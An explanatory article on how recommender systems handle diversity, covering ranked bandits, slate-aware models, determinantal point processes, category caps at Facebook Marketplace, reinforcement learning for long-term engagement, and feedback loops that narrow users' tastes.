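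Because the user stops after one click, a page in a lower position can earn a reward only from users who didn't click on anything above it. Each learner therefore searches for the page that would get clicks from the most additional users. Chen and Karger's rule estimates a similar quantity from the documents' text, while ranked bandits measure it by experiment. The learners receive no description of the pages, and the algorithm never measures how different two pages are.

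Radlinski and colleagues use the query "jaguar" as an example of an ambiguous search. Suppose that out of 100 searchers, 50 want the car, 30 want the animal and 20 want the American football team. There are two pages about the car and one about each of the other meanings, and all searchers click on the first page about the meaning they want. Each car page would get 50 clicks if shown alone, so a pointwise model fills a two-page slate with the two car pages. The slate gets 50 clicks, all on the first page.

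With ranked bandits, the first learner also settles on a car page. In second position, the other car page then gets no clicks, the team page gets 20 and the animal page gets 30, so the second learner settles on the animal page and the slate gets 80 clicks. A learner for a third position would choose the team page, and everyone would find what they wanted.

The second learner may get this wrong at first. While the first learner is still choosing at random, it often puts the animal or the team on top, which leaves all 50 car searchers for the second position. On average, a car page in second position then gets 25 clicks per 100 searches, compared with 22.5 for the animal page. The animal page does better only once the first learner favours car pages. The theory therefore requires bandit algorithms that can handle rewards that change over time.

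### What ranked bandits guarantee

Let OPT be the number of clicks that the best fixed slate would have received over T searches, if the designers had known every user's tastes in advance. Radlinski and colleagues prove that

expected clicks ≥ (1 − 1/e) × OPT − k × R(T)

Here k is the number of positions, T is the number of searches, and 1 − 1/e is about 0.63. The regret, R(T), is the number of clicks a single learner can lose while it learns which pages to show. With the bandit algorithm used in the proof, regret grows roughly as √(T × n × log n) for n pages. This is slower than the growth in searches, so the average loss per search shrinks towards zero. Halving that average takes about four times as many searches.

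The factor of 0.63 comes from filling positions one at a time. At each step, some page from the best slate would add at least 1/k of the clicks by which the current slate falls short of OPT. Each position therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, apart from regret. After k positions, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of OPT, which is always below 1/e, or about 0.37. For a slate of two pages, the guarantee is 75%.

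A variant of the "jaguar" example shows how the algorithm can fall short. Suppose half of 100 searchers want the car and half want the animal, and an overview page satisfies 30 people in each group. The algorithm puts the overview page first because it gets 60 clicks there, while a page about the car or the animal would get 50. Adding either of those pages second brings only 20 more clicks, for a total of 80. The best slate pairs the car page with the animal page and gets 100. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a 1 − 1/e share of the best slate's clicks in every case, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

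The paper tests the method only in simulation. The simulated population had 20 users with about 6.5 topics of interest on average, and the system chose five documents out of 50. Ranked bandits got clearly more clicks than a fixed ranking by each document's true popularity. A simpler method did better still. It tries every document in the first position a set number of times, keeps the one with the most clicks, and moves on to the next position. With 1,000 trials per document, it nearly matched the best possible slate, but the trials took 250,000 searches. The simpler method also never revisits a choice, so it can fail badly if users' tastes change. The simulated users behaved as the theory assumes, so the results show that the algorithm works under those assumptions but are weak evidence of how real people would respond.

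Three of those assumptions limit the method's use for a modern feed. It learns one ranking for one query from a large crowd of searchers, whereas a feed builds a separate slate for each person from items that may be only hours old, so learning each position by trial and error would take far too long. In *Ranked Bandits in Metric Spaces*, Slivkins, Radlinski and Gollapudi (2013) added information about how similar documents are and found that learning became faster by orders of magnitude. The goal was still to maximize the share of satisfied users, and similarity only helped the system apply what it had learned about one page to others like it.

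The method also assumes that each user clicks at most once, which is not how people use a scrolling feed.

The third assumption is that all clicks are worth the same, which is a problem for platforms that train on viewing time. Suppose each of four videos appeals to a different quarter of users, who would watch it for 40 minutes, and everyone would click on a fifth video and watch it for 11 minutes. A learner rewarded in minutes puts the fifth video first, because the others average only 10 across all users. Everyone clicks on it and stops there, so the slate earns 11 minutes per user when it could have earned 40. Radlinski and colleagues acknowledge that, when payoffs differ in size, this way of building a slate can produce one that is worse than the best by a factor of nearly k. They suggest that the simpler method could avoid the problem by always showing documents in order of payoff.

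### Giving the model the neighbouring videos

Mahajan and colleagues took a more direct approach on Facebook's video service, Watch. They still had the model predict engagement, but also gave it information about the videos higher up in the feed.

First, they checked whether repetition was causing errors. For each video, they measured its similarity to the average of the five videos before it, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a video's content and topics. They then compared predicted with actual engagement:

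calibration = total predicted engagements / total actual engagements

A value of 1 means the predictions are right on average, and 1.04 means the model overestimates engagement by 4%. The more a video resembled those just above it, the more the old pointwise model overestimated its engagement. The error exceeded 4% in the higher similarity groups, which made up about 40% of the sample. This is direct evidence that people engage less with similar videos shown close together and that the pointwise model did not account for this.

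The new model had ten additional inputs, including the average embedding of nearby videos, the similarity between the current video and each video above it, and the overlap in topics. With these inputs, calibration was roughly the same at every level of similarity. The model's prediction error on recorded data fell by 0.85% to 1.4% for three types of engagement.

When the system builds a feed, the old model still ranks the candidates first. The new model then fills the feed from the top. For each position, it rescores a limited set of candidates given the videos already chosen and adds the highest-scoring one. To keep the delay short, the system selects only the first few videos at the start and adds more as the user scrolls.

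In a live test, engagement rose by 1.7% and the number of daily users rose by 1.5% according to the abstract, or 1.6% according to the results section. The daily gains grew during the test, so novelty alone probably doesn't explain them.

Mahajan and colleagues conclude that optimising for engagement can introduce diversity if the model receives inputs related to diversity. The calibration results support part of this, since a model that lowers its estimates for repeats tends to spread them out. But the paper doesn't report how varied the feeds were before or after the change. It also doesn't separate the effect of the similarity inputs from that of adding a second ranking pass.

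Nobody told the model to prefer variety, so if some users engage more with a second video on the same subject, it can learn to give them more repetition. Mahajan and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the system adds variety only for users and videos that would otherwise lose engagement. But the designers decided which kinds of repetition the model could detect. If the embeddings represent topic but not political outlook, the model can learn that people tire of tax videos but not that they tire of hearing one side of the tax debate.

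The method also accounts for how the videos above affect each video's score, but not for how that video affects those below. It can therefore choose a video that gets a click but makes the next three less appealing, so the resulting feed may not be the one that would get the most total engagement.

### Ranking the slate as a whole

In principle, a model could avoid this by comparing complete slates. But there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose and order ten items from a pool of 100, so no system can score them all. Listwise rankers process all the candidates together, which lets each item's score depend on the others. Generative rankers build the slate one item at a time, and each choice depends on the earlier ones.

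*Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation* (Réda, Rigaux and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent work of this kind, including neural networks and reinforcement learning systems that optimise the whole page, and a 2025 method that uses a large language model. Most of these methods work only on a small pool that earlier stages have filtered for relevance, because their computing time grows too quickly with the number of items. Some also need designers to specify the categories or interests that the slate should cover. The paper adds that the language model method raises privacy issues and gives designers little control over the balance between relevance and variety.

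Even a ranker that takes the whole slate as input can't add items that retrieval left out, and it will learn to vary the slate only if the training signal rewards variety.

### Diversity rules in deployed systems

Large platforms still add variety by other means. YouTube's engineers described one such system in a 2018 paper by Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues, *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*. A determinantal point process is a formula that gives a set of items a high score if the items are both good and different from each other. For two items with quality scores q₁ and q₂ and a similarity of s, the set's score is

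q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

Two heist thrillers, each with a quality of 0.9, score about 0.12 as a pair if their similarity to each other is 0.9. Replacing one with a documentary that has a quality of only 0.6, but a similarity of 0.2 to the remaining thriller, raises the score to about 0.28. Two identical items always score zero, however good they are. For longer slates, the formula uses the determinant of a table of qualities and similarities, which accounts for all the items together.

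Wilhelm and colleagues say that the simple rules many recommenders use are poor models of how much variety people want. Their system combined the determinantal formula with a re-ranking step and substantially increased short-term and long-term engagement.

X uses a simple rule and a determinantal step. The simple rule limits how much of the feed one author can fill. In the August 2026 configuration, each post's score is multiplied by

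0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^m

where m is the number of posts by the same author that are already ahead of it. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. However many posts there are, none falls below 25%.

Suppose one author has written four political arguments, each with the score of 0.134 calculated earlier. The rule reduces the second argument's score to 0.084, the third's to 0.059 and the fourth's to 0.046. The joke from the same example, with a score of 0.057, now ranks above the fourth argument. Without the rule, it would rank below all four.

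X says in its code description that the rule is meant to make feeds diverse. The rule depends only on who wrote a post, so ten accounts can still fill a feed with ten versions of the same joke.

The determinantal step can catch some of that repetition. In May, Bessi (2026) described it as experimental in *xAI*, a close reading of the code. The August configuration included a setting for it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports the value as 0.65, on a scale where 1 favours the original score and 0 favours variety. The step works on roughly the top 150 posts, and X then sorts the posts it selects by their original scores. Mick found another rule in the early December release that would show only the best-scoring copy when several accounts post the same image, but X had switched it off.

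Some of X's other adjustments probably reduce variety. For instance, X cuts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 25%, which favours familiar sources.

Antipov describes the determinantal step as deliberately giving up some ranking score for variety. But that score ignores how posts affect each other, so a slate with a lower total score could still get more likes and replies.

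### Facebook Marketplace's category caps

The clearest recent evidence on such rules comes from Facebook Marketplace. *PCap* (Yuan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) limited how many candidates each product category could contribute at the retrieval stage. Several retrieval systems each fetch more items than they need, and the combined pool can fill up with the user's favourite category before ranking begins.

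The company tested the caps in two phases, each lasting several weeks. The first compared no cap with a fairly uniform one, which was looser for buyers and the same for everyone else. The second compared personalised caps with the uniform ones. Yuan and colleagues divided users into six roughly equal groups according to the entropy of the categories they had clicked on. They then tried different caps on live traffic and kept narrowing the search around those that performed best on engagement.

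| Change in | Uniform caps compared with none | Personalised caps compared with uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Listings viewed | +0.309%* | +0.224%* |
| Clicks on a listing | +0.031% | +0.225%* |
| Conversations in which the seller replied | −0.260% | +0.111% |
| Visits to Marketplace | +0.047% | +0.171%* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

With uniform caps, people saw more listings, but the changes in clicks, conversations and visits were too small to distinguish from chance. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as wider exposure without deeper engagement. That is plausible, but they report no diversity score for the first phase, and more views don't by themselves show that the listings were more varied. As in Airbnb's tests, people may also view more listings because they are struggling to find what they want.

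Personalised caps raised both clicks and visits by giving less variety to people who had clicked on few categories and more to people who had clicked on many. Compared with uniform caps, the diversity of the feed from its second page onwards fell by 1.05% in the least diverse group and 0.92% in the next, and rose by 0.25% in the most diverse group. Averaged over the six groups, diversity fell by about 0.35%, even though the project was meant to improve it.

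This is what instrumental diversity would look like. Once the company used engagement to set the strength of the rule, variety increased where it helped engagement and decreased where it didn't. However, past clicks are an imperfect guide to how much variety someone wants. A person may have clicked only on furniture because the feed showed little else.

### Why the rules remain

These rules could be there to correct a failure to optimise engagement, or they could serve a different goal.

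There is a strong case that adding variety corrects an error in the ranking when it raises engagement, as YouTube's engineers report it did. If re-ranking a list for variety gets more engagement, the original list wasn't the best one for engagement, even if the model accurately scored each video alone. Facebook Watch shows how this error can arise, since its old model overestimated engagement with repeats and a model given more information did not. X's author rule fits too, because its model has no information that it has just ranked three posts by the same person. On this view, a hand-written rule is a simple substitute for information that the scoring model lacks.

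Published successes probably overstate how often this works, since companies have more reason to write about changes that raised engagement than about those that didn't. Airbnb reported that a diversity re-ranker had a neutral or slightly negative effect, and the uniform caps on Marketplace had no measurable effect on clicks. A rule that is right on average can also be wrong for many people. For example, X's published formula applies the same reduction to a fourth post by the same author whether the user is tired of that author or wants to read everything they write.

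Other organisations, such as the French service pass Culture, want variety because they aim to broaden their users' cultural habits. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025) built a recommender for pass Culture, which they describe in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*. They call diversifying recommendations without hurting core business metrics a significant challenge for the industry. Such a service may count it as a success when a young person tries theatre for the first time, even if another concert would have been more likely to get a click. Training on clicks wouldn't produce that variety, however much the model knew about the slate.

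A determinantal step can serve engagement or broad exposure for its own sake, so its presence doesn't reveal why a company uses it. How the company sets the step's strength is more informative. Marketplace tuned its caps to engagement and accepted less variety for most users. A company that wanted broad exposure for its own sake would have had a reason to keep the uniform caps. X has published the settings of its diversity rules, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found only one ranking change documented from start to finish, a boost for posts by people who follow each other.

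A direct test would be to train a model on engagement with full information about the slate, then remove the diversity rule for some users. If engagement stayed the same, the rule had only been making up for missing information. If engagement rose, the rule had been reducing engagement for the sake of some other goal. None of the papers on YouTube, Facebook Watch or Marketplace reports a test like this.

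The distinction may become harder to draw as companies automate the settings. Réda and colleagues propose a system that adjusts the weight on diversity after each round, raising it when varied recommendations get positive feedback and lowering it when they don't, though a designer still writes the diversity term. The researchers tested the system on film ratings and drug data, using a model in place of live users.

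A rule requiring variety can also seem to reduce engagement only because of how engagement is measured. Wang, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* that recommenders focused too heavily on short-term engagement keep people from exploring their different interests. A rule that loses a few clicks today could then make up for them if users return more often over the following months.

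## Whether training for long-term engagement favours variety

A company could train its recommender directly on whether users return. If repetition drives people away, the system should learn to avoid it without a rule for variety. Simulations support this argument, but the evidence from real platforms is limited and mixed.

### The argument from boredom

In a post about Instagram notifications, Meta (2020) illustrated the argument with a model from probability theory, an urn of coloured balls in which each colour stands for one of a user's interests. In a Pólya urn, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, so colours that come up early tend to become more common. Meta compares this to a recommender that engages a user heavily at first but then bores them and loses their engagement. In the opposite kind of urn, the draws gradually even out the colours.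 A recommender that works like this preserves a range of interests but never really engages the user in the short run. The best amount of variety should lie in between, but the urn model doesn't show where.

Reinforcement learning is a way to find it by trial and error. At each step the system observes a state, such as the user's history and the items shown so far. It then takes an action, which here means choosing the next item, and receives a reward, such as 1 for a click. The system learns to choose the action with the highest expected value, counting later rewards as well as the immediate one:

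value = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …

The discount factor, γ, sets how much later responses count in training. At 0, only the next response counts, as in ordinary click prediction. At 0.75, a click ten items later counts about 6% as much as an immediate one, and at 0.9 it counts about 35% as much.

Suppose a user clicks on 12% of football clips and 8% of cooking clips, whatever came before. After a clip that repeats the previous clip's topic, the user has an 80% chance of scrolling on. After any other clip, the chance is 95%. Repetition doesn't lower the click rate here, so a model that predicts clicks would show only football, even with full information about the slate. The expected discounted clicks for two ways of filling the feed, both starting with football, are as follows.

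| Discount factor | Football only | Football and cooking in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 1 (no discount) | 0.69 | 2.01 |

Alternating becomes the better choice once the discount factor passes about 0.65. With no discounting (a factor of 1), it is much better, because the user sees 20 clips on average instead of about six.

The example assumes that repetition makes people leave. If the user were as likely to stay after a repeat as after a different kind of clip, showing only football would be the best choice at every discount factor. The system also has to recognise which clips are alike and have enough data on what people do after varied and repetitive runs.

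### FeedRec: an early test

Zou, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, tested the idea with data from the Chinese online retailer JD.com. Their system, FeedRec, recommends one product at a time in an endless feed. Its state is the user's browsing sequence, including clicks, skips, purchases and the time spent on each item. Its reward is a weighted sum:

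reward = w₁ × clicks + w₂ × depth + w₃ × β / (days until the next visit)

Depth is the number of items the user scrolls through, and β is a scaling constant. The last term is larger when the user returns sooner. The reward has no diversity term. In the main experiment, the weights were 1 for clicks and 0.005 each for depth and return time, and the discount factor was 0.9.

Earlier researchers had added variety to recommendations, hoping to raise engagement. Zou and colleagues objected that nobody knew how much variety would engage people most, so adding more might not help. They wanted to see whether a system could find the right amount by optimising engagement directly.

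They began with a simulation of 1,000 users and 5,000 items, each described by its mix of ten topics. Simulated users were more likely to click on items close to their own interests. But whether they kept scrolling, and how soon they came back, depended on how different the recommended items were from each other. The researchers tried two versions of this link:

- linear: P(stay) = a × variety + b
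- peaked: P(stay) = exp(−(variety − μ)² / σ)

In the linear version, more variety always makes users more likely to stay. In the peaked (quadratic) version, users are most likely to stay when variety equals μ, and less likely when it is lower or higher. The time between visits follows the same two patterns.

Over two million simulated episodes, FeedRec converged on the best level of variety in both versions. The peaked version is a clear case of instrumental diversity, because the system supplied only as much variety as kept users browsing. The simulation shows that a system rewarded for depth and return visits can learn a link between variety and users staying. It is not evidence that real people behave this way, because the researchers built that link into the simulated users.

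The second experiment used 17 days of real logs from July 2018, covering 471,822 users and 456,805 products. Zou and colleagues trained on the first 15 days and tested on the last two. They estimated FeedRec's performance from the logs, without showing its recommendations to shoppers, by giving more weight to sessions in which the old system had made choices that FeedRec favoured. They trained FeedRec with four versions of the reward and compared the results with existing models. NARM was the strongest of the existing models that didn't use reinforcement learning.

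| System | Clicks per visit | Items browsed per visit | Days between visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 2.30 | 15.4 | 11.0 |
| FeedRec, rewarded for clicks | 2.62 | 18.1 | 7.0 |
| FeedRec, rewarded for depth | 2.82 | 21.8 | 4.9 |
| FeedRec, rewarded for quick return | 3.72 | 23.5 | 3.9 |
| FeedRec, rewarded for all three | 4.03 | 25.6 | 3.9 |

A system rewarded when users returned quickly was estimated to get more clicks than one rewarded for clicks. The estimates are hard to take literally, because the same method put the average gap between visits at 18.3 days for one of the older models, when the longest gap in the data was 17 days. The ranking of the systems may still be right, but the result would be a strong argument for long-term rewards only if the estimates were reliable.

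The evidence on variety is weaker still. For each system, Zou and colleagues sampled 300 state-action pairs, each combining a user's situation with an item the system was reasonably likely to recommend. They plotted the diversity of the recommendations against engagement and concluded that FeedRec favoured more diverse items. The paper gives no average, effect size or significance test. It also gives no diversity figures for the four versions of the reward, which could have shown whether rewarding return visits leads to more variety than rewarding clicks. FeedRec differed from the older models in its architecture and training method as well as its reward, so even a clear difference in the plot would have several possible causes.

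### Do people leave when content repeats?

The best evidence for the boredom argument comes from Pinterest, where people browse and save images and videos. He, He and colleagues (2026) describe the home feed's diversity step in an engineering post, *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home feed*. When the company removed the step, immediate actions such as saves rose on the first day but fell below their usual level by the second week, and sessions became shorter. Removing the determinantal process that Pinterest used at the time cut a measure of time spent by more than 2% after the first week.

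Training on first-day saves would have favoured repetition, whereas training on two weeks of behaviour would have discouraged it. However, the post doesn't report how large the changes in saves were, and boredom may not explain all of the decline. He and colleagues point out that a less diverse feed also narrows the behaviour the system learns from, which makes later recommendations even less diverse.

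Such reversals seem to be unusual. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that the short-run and long-run effects of a change usually have the same sign, and that published work overstates reversals because they are more interesting. In an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The participants named content quality or relevance, aggressive monetisation in games, and pricing as areas where reversals are more common, but did not name diversity.

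Effects change in size more often than in direction. Sigerson and colleagues cite YouTube's test of its diversity step, in which the number of people watching at least one video a day rose, and the gain kept growing for more than four months. Participants said that on social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a one-week test captures only about 15% of it. A company that relies on short tests may therefore underestimate the benefit of variety even when it gets the direction right.

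Within a single session, similarity may keep people watching. *WatchLens* (2026) gives limited evidence of this from a platform for running experiments on video recommendation. Thirty students used the platform for at least 20 minutes a day over four days, with a pool of 1,000 popular short videos in five categories. Everyone's home feed drew evenly from all five categories, but the suggestions beside each video were based on similarity for one group and followed a different policy for the other. Suggestions based on similarity led to longer sessions on all four measures, and cumulative watch time changed the most.

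This counts against the simplest version of the boredom argument, in which each repeat makes people more likely to leave. But the sample was small, and four days is too short to see a decline like the one Pinterest found in the second week. The students could also go back to a varied home feed whenever they tired of a subject. People may like a run of similar videos once they have chosen a subject, but still want a variety of subjects to choose from.

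Another Pinterest paper suggests that the kind of variety matters. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour on a single day that predicts whether an occasional user will become a regular one. They started with people who were active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks.

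The researchers compared each person's behaviour with that person's own recent habits, adjusting for how many items they had seen. Light engagement with many categories then predicted a lower chance of becoming a regular user, while deep engagement across different categories predicted a higher one. Without that adjustment, both appeared to predict a higher chance. These are correlations, and the model predicted only moderately well, but they suggest that a reward for return visits would not favour every kind of variety. For example, a feed that gets people to glance at ten subjects could do worse than one that gets them absorbed in three.

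### What later systems learned

*RecoMind* comes closest to directly testing the effect of the reward horizon. Ben Ayed, Feng and colleagues (2025), also at Pinterest, compared two ways of ranking videos for 40 million users in a live experiment. One picked the videos with the highest predicted chance of an immediate save. The other used reinforcement learning to maximise the discounted total of predicted saves over the session. Both relied on the same signal and ranked videos that the retrieval stage had already selected.

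The reinforcement learning system increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. Saves rose by 3.69%, and sessions with at least ten interactions rose by 4.71%. Ben Ayed and colleagues report that diversity did not change and treat this as reassurance that the new system had no unwanted side effects, but they give no figures and don't say how they measured diversity. If a separate diversity rule adjusted the feed after ranking, it could also have hidden a difference.

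The result still counts against the idea that any longer horizon brings variety, since engagement rose substantially without a gain in variety. The design may help explain this. The discount factor was 0.75, which put about two thirds of the total weight on the first four videos, and variety has only a small advantage in the football example at that discount factor. The reward also stopped at the end of the session, so the system could not learn that repetition keeps people from coming back the next day.

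The training method may also have hidden boredom within sessions from the system, which learned from a simulator built on Pinterest's existing prediction model. In the simulator, a user left only when the predicted chance of leaving passed a threshold (the paper gives 0.5 as an example). If several similar videos in a row raised that chance from 5% to 20%, a real audience would shrink quickly, but the simulated user would stay. The system could still learn to avoid repetition if repetition lowered the predicted chance of a save.

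Return visits are difficult to train on because they are rare, come late and are hard to attribute to any one recommendation. Companies therefore tend to use earlier behaviour instead. At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues rewarded the home feed for recommendations that led to further actions, such as downloads and screenshots, later in the session. Weekly users rose by 0.1%, and sessions with at least one meaningful action rose by 0.36%. The researchers report no measure of variety for this test, so it does not show whether rewarding deeper sessions broadens what people engage with.

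They did report such a measure for a different reward, which doubled the weight of training examples in which someone had engaged with a Pin unlike any of their established interests. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more "use cases", Pinterest's term for these distinct interests, rose by 0.18%, and saves from the home feed rose by 0.42%. The test shows that rewarding novelty can increase both breadth and engagement. Because the designers had built novelty into the reward, it doesn't show that a system rewarded for return visits will discover novelty by itself.

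*ConAlign* (2026) reports that in a live test at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, daily users rose by 0.069% and people gave sustained positive feedback to more categories of video over seven days. Content within sessions also became less concentrated, and short-term measures such as viewing time held steady or improved. The test has a similar limitation, however, because the change corrected biases in the training data that had hidden some of people's interests and did not lengthen the reward horizon. The result supports the view that breadth and retention can rise together, but does not show whether training on retention would have produced the breadth.

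A system may fail to learn to vary its recommendations even when variety would earn more reward. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a two-part system in a simulator based on Kuaishou data. A large language model first chose which categories to recommend from, steering away from those the user had seen too often, and reinforcement learning then picked videos within the chosen categories. Simulated users stayed longer with the two-part system than with reinforcement learning alone, even though both aimed at long-term satisfaction.

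Xia and colleagues attribute the difficulty to sparse data. In one of their two datasets, the logs covered only 0.7% of the possible pairs of users and videos, which makes it hard for a system to learn the effects of long sequences of recommendations. The ranking of the methods also depends on the simulator's rule for when users leave, so live tests could produce a different ranking. But if the problem is general, designers may have to add variety by hand to get the long-term engagement that the reward was meant to produce by itself.

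### Rewarding curiosity

Another approach is to reward curiosity, which is one reason people might want variety. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (Li and Tuzhilin, 2026) starts from a psychological theory in which curiosity comes from noticing a gap between what one knows and what one wants to know. Someone who has seen a hundred heist films learns little from another, while someone who has never seen anything like a documentary about bank fraud may not know enough to wonder about one.

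Their measure combines how far an item is from what the user already knows, how much the user knows about similar items, and the size of gap the user has recently become used to. Curiosity is greatest when

gap = usual gap × (1 − familiarity)

where familiarity runs from 0 to 1. A person whose usual gap is 4 is most curious about items at a distance of 3 if familiarity is 0.25, but at a distance of 1 if it is 0.75. In a survey of 283 people who rated their curiosity about films, the measure's correlation with the ratings was about 0.6. Older measures of unexpectedness and surprise did almost as well, but their formulas don't predict that the most intriguing distance shrinks as people become more familiar with similar items. The survey found this pattern.

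Li and Tuzhilin then added curiosity to the score of a standard recommender and tested the result on three sets of recorded data. Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the item a person chose was among the top ten recommendations. Diversity is the average distance between those ten items, so it can only be compared within a dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy without curiosity | Accuracy with curiosity | Diversity without curiosity | Diversity with curiosity |
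|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (local businesses) | 0.409 | 0.512 | 0.200 | 0.480 |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.422 | 0.495 | 0.260 | 0.378 |
| Alibaba-Youku (short videos) | 0.113 | 0.216 | 0.040 | 0.090 |

Accuracy and slate diversity rose together on all three datasets. The curiosity score rates each item separately, so the gain in slate diversity was a by-product. Li and Tuzhilin also chose the weight on curiosity by accuracy alone. On the film data, accuracy peaked at a weight of about 0.4 and fell at higher weights, much as FeedRec's peaked simulation would suggest.

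However, the designers added an objective that favours some distance from what the user already knows, so the variety did not emerge from an ordinary engagement reward. The system also had no long-term reward. The original recommender left a lot of room for improvement. On Yelp, two standard diversity re-rankers raised accuracy to 0.468 and 0.473, more than half of the gain that curiosity achieved. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from breaking up repetitive lists, which methods not based on curiosity can also do.

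Li and Tuzhilin also ran a live test on a large Asian video platform in 2021, with 516,201 users over one month. The share of recommendations that people clicked rose by 2.75 percentage points, and viewing time rose by 0.71 minutes per recommendation. The effect on clicks was 13.8 percentage points lower for people over 60 than for those who hadn't given their age. The platform has since adopted the method. But the live test didn't measure diversity, so the evidence that curiosity raises variety and engagement together comes only from the recorded data.

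## How learning from its own recommendations can narrow a system

A recommender collects most of its data on items it chose to show. Pinterest's engineers cited this to explain why removing their diversity step did more damage over time.

1. The system estimates how likely the user is to engage with each item and shows the items with the highest estimates.
2. The user responds to those items and has no chance to respond to the others.
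3. The system retrains on the responses. It becomes more certain about the kinds of items it showed and learns little about the rest.
4. The retrained system chooses again, usually from the same kinds of items.

According to *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023), this loop confines users to an increasingly narrow set of content and leaves much of the catalogue undiscovered. This narrowing can happen even to a user with broad tastes.

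### How bad luck becomes permanent

Suppose a user clicks on 12% of cooking clips and 10% of football clips. A new system shows the user 20 of each. By chance, the user clicks on one cooking clip and three football clips, so the system estimates a click rate of 5% for cooking and 15% for football. From then on it shows only football. The football estimate gradually falls towards the true 10%, but stays above the 5% estimate for cooking. The cooking estimate never changes, because the system never shows another cooking clip.

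Such bad luck is common. The chance of getting one click or none from the first 20 cooking clips is about 29%.

Exploration means showing items whose appeal is uncertain to learn about the user's tastes. Suppose every twentieth clip comes from the category with the lower estimate. If clicks arrive at their average rates, the cooking estimate overtakes the football estimate after about 1,060 clips, and the system switches to cooking. The results after 2,000 clips are as follows.

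| Policy | Football estimate | Cooking estimate | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration | 10.0% | 5.0% | 200 |
| One clip in 20 is exploratory | 10.1% | 11.9% | 219 |

Exploration reduces clicks when the early estimates are right. If the user clicks on only 5% of cooking clips, the 100 exploratory clips lower the total from 200 clicks to 195.

In this example, exploration corrects a mistake but doesn't produce an even mix, since the feed goes from 95% football to 95% cooking. More refined methods explore most where the system has the least data. Thompson sampling, for instance, draws a random click rate for each category from the range that is plausible given the data, then shows the category with the highest draw. If the system starts by treating all click rates as equally likely, one click on 20 cooking clips leaves a wide range, and about 36% of the draws are above 10%. After 10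 clicks on 200 clips, only about 1% of the draws are above 10%. The variety that exploration adds therefore fades as data accumulate, unless new items arrive or tastes change.

### How retraining makes users more alike

The same loop affects the whole catalogue. A popular video has plenty of data behind it, so the system can recommend it with confidence, which brings it more views and more data and increases popularity bias. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a similar problem for groups of users whom a model serves badly, because they generate less data and the model then keeps serving them badly. The paper argues that variety can help the system learn when its predictions of what a user wants are very uncertain.

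*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated the effect of repeated retraining on 100 users whose tastes never changed. At each step, every user chose one new item to consume, based on what they knew about the items and how high the recommender ranked them. The researchers compared four standard recommenders with random recommendations and with an ideal system that knew everyone's true tastes.

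They then paired each user with the person the system considered most similar and measured how much their consumption overlapped. When a recommender trained only once, the overlap was slightly greater than under the ideal system, but the difference soon faded. When it retrained at each of 90 steps, the overlap rose above the ideal system's level and kept growing, without a matching increase in how much users benefited from the items. Users whose behaviour had converged most tended to benefit least.

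This happens because the training data reflect both what people want and what the system showed them, and standard methods treat all of it as evidence of their preferences. In a preliminary test, weighting observations differently to correct for this made users better off and less alike.

The overlap between users that Chaney and colleagues measured is better evidence of a loss of aggregate diversity than of individual diversity. They conclude that retraining leads people to consume a narrower range of items, but two people who both watch a bit of everything can also overlap completely.

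Corrections may also stop working over time. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review, found that researchers test most corrections on a single round of training. In simulations with many rounds, some that worked at first later failed.

### When recommendations change tastes

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, dropped the assumption of fixed tastes. In the simplest version of their model, each showing changes the user's interest in an item by the rule

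next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

The sign of k matters most. If b is 0 and k is 0.1, each showing strengthens the interest, and after ten showings it is 2.6 times its original level. If k is −0.1, the interest falls to about a third of its original level after ten showings, much as it would if the user were getting bored. Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it can drift without limit from where it began.

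In one simulation, a user saw five items at a time from a catalogue of 100. A click changed the user's interest in an item by a small amount, and a missed click changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction. Under every system except random recommendation, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items. A system with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests caused faster drift in those interests than systems that had to learn from clicks. A system that picked the items whose appeal grew most with exposure caused the fastest drift and also maximised long-term engagement.

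In the football example, the feed stays on the wrong subject because the system has too little information about the user, whereas in this model better information speeds up the narrowing. The model also reverses the argument from boredom, because if exposure builds interest, training for long-term engagement can favor a narrower feed.

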